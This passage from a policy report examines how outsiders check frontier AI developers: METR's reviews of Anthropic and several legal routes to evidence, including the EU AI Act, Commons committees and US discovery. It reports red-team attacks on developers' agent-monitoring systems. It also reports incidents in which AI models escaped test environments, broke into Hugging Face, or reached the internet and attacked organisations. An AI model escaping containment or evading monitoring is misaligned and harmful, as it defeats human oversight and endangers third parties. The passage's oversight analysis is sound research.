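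The outsiders had a wider scope. In 2025, METR accepted that Anthropic's nine routes to sabotage covered the risk well enough. The DeepMind reviewers drew up their own routes to harm, including one in which a model causes a disaster through ordinary unreliability, which a case about scheming does not consider. A reviewer who spends weeks discussing the developer's argument in the developer's terms may be less likely to notice a missing hazard, as Leveson warned. Invited reviewers can still notice such gaps, as METR did in May 2026 when it criticized Anthropic for overlooking acceleration before full automation.

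METR has also used inside access to attack developers' safeguards. It reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, with similar results. These attacks tested the safeguards themselves, whereas a review of a risk report mostly tests what the company has written about them. The attackers found concrete faults quickly, but no neutral team did the same job for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the instruction to attack.

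### Is METR a real check?

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an earlier statement in which METR said that people should not consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop methods that others could use. By October 2026, Anthropic was giving outside evaluators a much heavier responsibility, presenting their work as a way to make its decisions publicly accountable.

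METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025, and in March, May and November 2026, that the risk under review was low. This could mean that the risk was low, or that METR was too timid to say otherwise. The endorsements would be stronger evidence that the risk was low if anyone knew how often METR would endorse a dangerous system, and measuring that would take a planted-flaw test. The best evidence of METR's independence is what it published against Anthropic's interests, particularly the May 2026 verdict and its suggestion that the company had crossed its own threshold.

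Financial dependence is a weaker objection. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, apart from free use of its models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably survive without Anthropic's support. But no donor can supply Anthropic's internal data, and reviewers can become loyal to a company without being paid by it. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's hardware does depend on it operationally, in at least the everyday sense.

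Cotra's objection extends beyond METR's relationship with any one company. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) argued that the industry was too eager to have outsiders verify safety claims that were too vague to verify. Cotra wanted investigators to produce new evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists would then have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, and a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

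Cotra wrote this in her own name, but it is a demanding standard for her employer, METR, whose assessment at Anthropic six weeks later did not meet it. She had acknowledged that secrets and limited staff would make perfect transparency impossible. She said that a careful reader could interpret METR's earlier investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face about as well as she could. That was not true of the Anthropic assessment, because most of its best evidence had been removed.

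Anthropic replies to such criticism that some information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who share what they can along with reasoned conclusions. This is a fair reason for some secrecy, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could increase the danger. Information given to METR can also leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believed that the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

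The reply does not explain why Anthropic should make the final decision on each redaction. In 2025, the company asked METR to say publicly whether each cut was justified, but METR could not overrule it. A third party with access to both the full and redacted versions could decide instead, since it would not need to own the secrets to weigh the danger of disclosing them against the public's interest. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in order to get the report. He also urged Congress to subpoena the full version, which would not require Anthropic's consent.

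## Legal powers to obtain evidence from AI developers

Anthropic decided what METR could see and which evidence METR could publish. A legal power can take those decisions away from a developer. The European Union's AI Act gives such powers to an investigator, and American court procedure gives them to the opposing party in a lawsuit. These powers differ in what they can force a company to hand over, who receives it and the penalty for refusing.

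### The EU AI Act, step by step

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and places extra duties on the developers of the most powerful ones. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and has been able to impose penalties since 2 August 2026.

Scientists can prompt an investigation by sending an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60 experts to advise the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90*, the official text of the procedure, lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". An alert needs a majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means at least 31 votes. Asking the Commission to request information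 from a developer takes only a third, or 20, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The lower threshold makes sense because the panel may need the information to decide whether an alert is justified. The Commission does not have to act on an alert or a request.

The Commission can also start on its own initiative by requesting information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to draw up, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. It must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline. A developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" risks a fine. Anthropic rechecked one of its answers to METR's 2025 checklist only after METR asked for details. The risk of a fine gives developers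 more reason to check such answers before submitting them.

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can examine the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, which is broadly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is a connection that lets one program use another.)

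The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access can include a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the machines that host it, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

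The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider their earlier appointments by the Commission, whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can challenge an expert's independence but does not choose the expert, which removes the main weakness of the usual audit system in Gujarat. However, the regulation does not require random assignment or routine back-checks.

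Once it has findings, the European Commission can use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, misleading the Commission and refusing access to a model. A developer that expects the evidence to lead to lawsuits or drive away customers might still prefer to refuse access and pay the fine.

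Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus supporting evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the Commission's file without redactions, under confidentiality terms. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

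### An inquiry without an opponent

The developer therefore has a right of reply, which Fluet and Lanzi's model supports, but a critic has no comparable role. The implementing regulation mentions only one kind of outside complainant, downstream providers, which build products on a developer's model. The Commission must hear these complainants before it closes the case. Academics and campaign groups have no right to see the file, even though they might recognise an important line in a test log.

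The Commission both investigates and decides, a combination of roles long criticised in investigating judges. The court's power to review a fine protects developers, but it does not help if the Commission asks too few questions and never proposes a fine.

Articles 91 and 92 cover information and models, but neither mentions searching offices or questioning employees under oath. A company can have its lawyers prepare the written answers. In the reactor hearings, Daniel Ford could question the responsible official in person. An engineer who knows why the company dropped a test might reveal more under questioning than in a carefully edited reply.

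The AI Office may also have too few staff. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each assessment took a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, those 40 people could run 16 assessments at once, but only if they did nothing else.

### The first requests and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In both cases the models had escaped from test environments.

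By September, the Commission had sent its first reported requests under the new powers. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins.

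Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is a small but direct sign that regulators can use compulsory powers to ask for more than developers choose to offer. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies can yet tell whether the answers contained anything new.

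*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. Both break-ins happened during tests, and the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market or into service, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. According to an introductory passage to the Act, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

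The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue either way about an agent that hacks a real company, because the agent has affected the real world but its developer had not planned a real-world test. If the developer was already using the model for everyday work, the model had arguably gone into service and the exemption had ended. Bloomberg's sources suggested a third argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

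A broad reading of the exemption would weaken the Commission's main advantage over a court, which is that it can act before anyone suffers harm. The Commission might have to wait until a developer had started selling or using a model before examining it, and some of the most serious dangers, including sabotage of the developer's research, could arise earlier.

### A British request for METR's full report

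British MPs have tried to obtain material that a developer redacted from an existing review. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research. He gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

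Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White gave only this general reason for all the redactions, while accepting that they make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work".

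The committee replied the same day. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from a committee. His argument is reasonable, since Anthropic's stated worry was that competitors would benefit. The company could answer that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but it had already trusted METR's staff with the same evidence.

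Byrne's letters were requests. A Commons committee can also formally order people to attend and produce papers, but it has little power to punish those who refuse. The House of Commons last fined someone in 1666. An order for records held in the United States would be particularly hard to enforce.

### A reviewer the regulator can choose

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets British financial regulators require a bank or other financial firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The regulator decides what the report must cover and has to approve the reviewer. Since 2013 it can also appoint the reviewer directly. The firm pays in either case. Its contractors and other service providers must assist the reviewer, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce that duty.

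An AI regulator with this power could order a review of a developer's sabotage tests, choose METR or a competitor to carry it out, and charge the developer for it. The developer could not quietly withdraw partway through, as companies could in METR's joint assessment. The regulator would also need fewer specialists of its own.

The Gujarat experiment gives only partial support for this design, because it took both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the polluting plants. A consultancy approved by the regulator may still hope for other work from the developer it reviews. Direct appointment reduces this problem, as would limits on selling other services to the same developer.

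Skilled-person reports are normally confidential. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority commissioned one on the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling business customers. The regulator published a summary in 2017, and the Commons Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018. The Treasury Committee could get the report from a British regulator, an option Byrne's committee lacks unless a British public body also holds METR's full report.

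### Disclosure and cross-examination in American courts

In an American lawsuit, the opposing party can demand evidence from an AI developer. During discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange evidence, a plaintiff in federal court can demand documents that are relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs. For a claim about an unsafe model, these could include test logs, internal messages and early drafts of a risk report. The plaintiff can also question employees under oath, normally for up to seven hours each, and require the company to provide a witness to testify on its behalf. Lawyers can cross-examine witnesses again at trial.

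A judge can punish a company for disobeying a discovery order by holding it in contempt, treating disputed facts as proved against it, or deciding the case for the other side. If a company deliberately destroyed electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable. In Block and Parker's experiment, decision-makers did not reliably infer from silence on their own that the missing information was unfavourable.

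Before discovery begins, the plaintiff needs a plausible legal claim, and so needs some idea of what the company did wrong. Discovery helps most when a critic has a clue and can choose the questions, as in the correlated-information condition of the court experiments. It is less useful for a danger that no outsider suspects. The company can also withhold confidential legal advice, which gives it a reason to involve lawyers in awkward safety discussions.

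Evidence that a plaintiff obtains may never become public. Judges often issue protective orders that keep documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before trial. In one unusual case, the app developer Six4Three obtained internal Facebook documents through a lawsuit in California, and the court sealed them. In November 2018, Six4Three's founder brought them to London, where a Commons committee ordered him to hand them over. The order worked because he was in Britain. The committee published about 250 pages the following month.

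Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has revealed some of the company's internal history. In October 2025 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had written for board members on the conduct of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the transcript later became public. The testimony mainly concerned the company's leadership, so it is weak evidence that lawsuits will expose flaws in safety cases. OpenAI also used subpoenas in the case to demand documents from non-profits that had criticised it, a burden that a large developer can bear more easily than a small critic.

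Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Unlike most private plaintiffs, they have public funds and can often demand documents before deciding whether to sue. Their cases were only weeks old at the start of December, and exchanging evidence in a large lawsuit usually takes many months.

### State laws and voluntary pledges

American states have also passed laws that require developers to disclose information without a lawsuit. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law as passed requires them to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation,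 which is small compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline than California's law for reporting safety incidents, at 72 hours. Like California's law, it did not require outside review when it was signed. A reported incident could give a regulator or plaintiff a lead, but neither law gives outside critics access to a developer's test logs.

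Voluntary pledges, such as the White House accord and the Paris Call of November 2026, give outsiders less to rely on than legal powers do, because a developer that has signed one can still refuse a particular reviewer or document without being fined. The pledge may make refusing embarrassing, but only if outsiders learn of the refusal.

Britain still relies heavily on cooperation from developers. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a parliamentary question and answer, the minister said that the UK AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release, and mentioned its "strong relationships" with developers. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee's chair asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before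 Business Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026) says the committee may ask the companies whether safety testing before release should be compulsory.

### Before and after harm

| Route | What it can demand | Who receives it | Penalty for refusing | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request | Documents and answers about compliance | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Before or after harm, subject to the research exemption |
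| EU model evaluation | The model, including weights and source code | The Commission or its experts | The same | The same |
| Commons committee | Papers and witnesses | MPs, who may publish | Contempt of Parliament, with little practical force | Any time |
| Skilled-person review (finance only) | A report on a subject the regulator chooses | The regulator and the firm | Regulatory penalties | Any time |
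| American lawsuit | Relevant documents and sworn testimony | The opposing party, sometimes the public | Contempt, or losing part or all of the case | Usually after harm |
| California's law | A risk framework and incident reports | The public and the state | Up to $1 million per violation | Before release and after incidents |
| Voluntary pledge | Nothing | Whoever the developer chooses | None | When the developer agrees |

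Most lawsuits begin after someone has suffered harm, when the plaintiff knows roughly where to look for evidence. By the time the plaintiff obtains the documents, the developer may have replaced the model several times. A court can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous practice before it does more damage, but the plaintiff has to persuade a judge that the danger is real, often without the company's records.

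The prospect of a lawsuit can still influence a developer before anyone sues. A company that expects a hostile lawyer to read its test results may fix a flaw before release, or may avoid running the test unless a rule requires it.

A regulator can ask for evidence before release but has fewer clues about where to look. Even the Commission's reported investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents that the companies themselves had disclosed. A complete list of a developer's safety tests would help the regulator decide what to ask for. Article 91 appears to let the Commission demand such a list where it is necessary to assess compliance, although a developer could invoke the research exemption for tests on an unreleased model.
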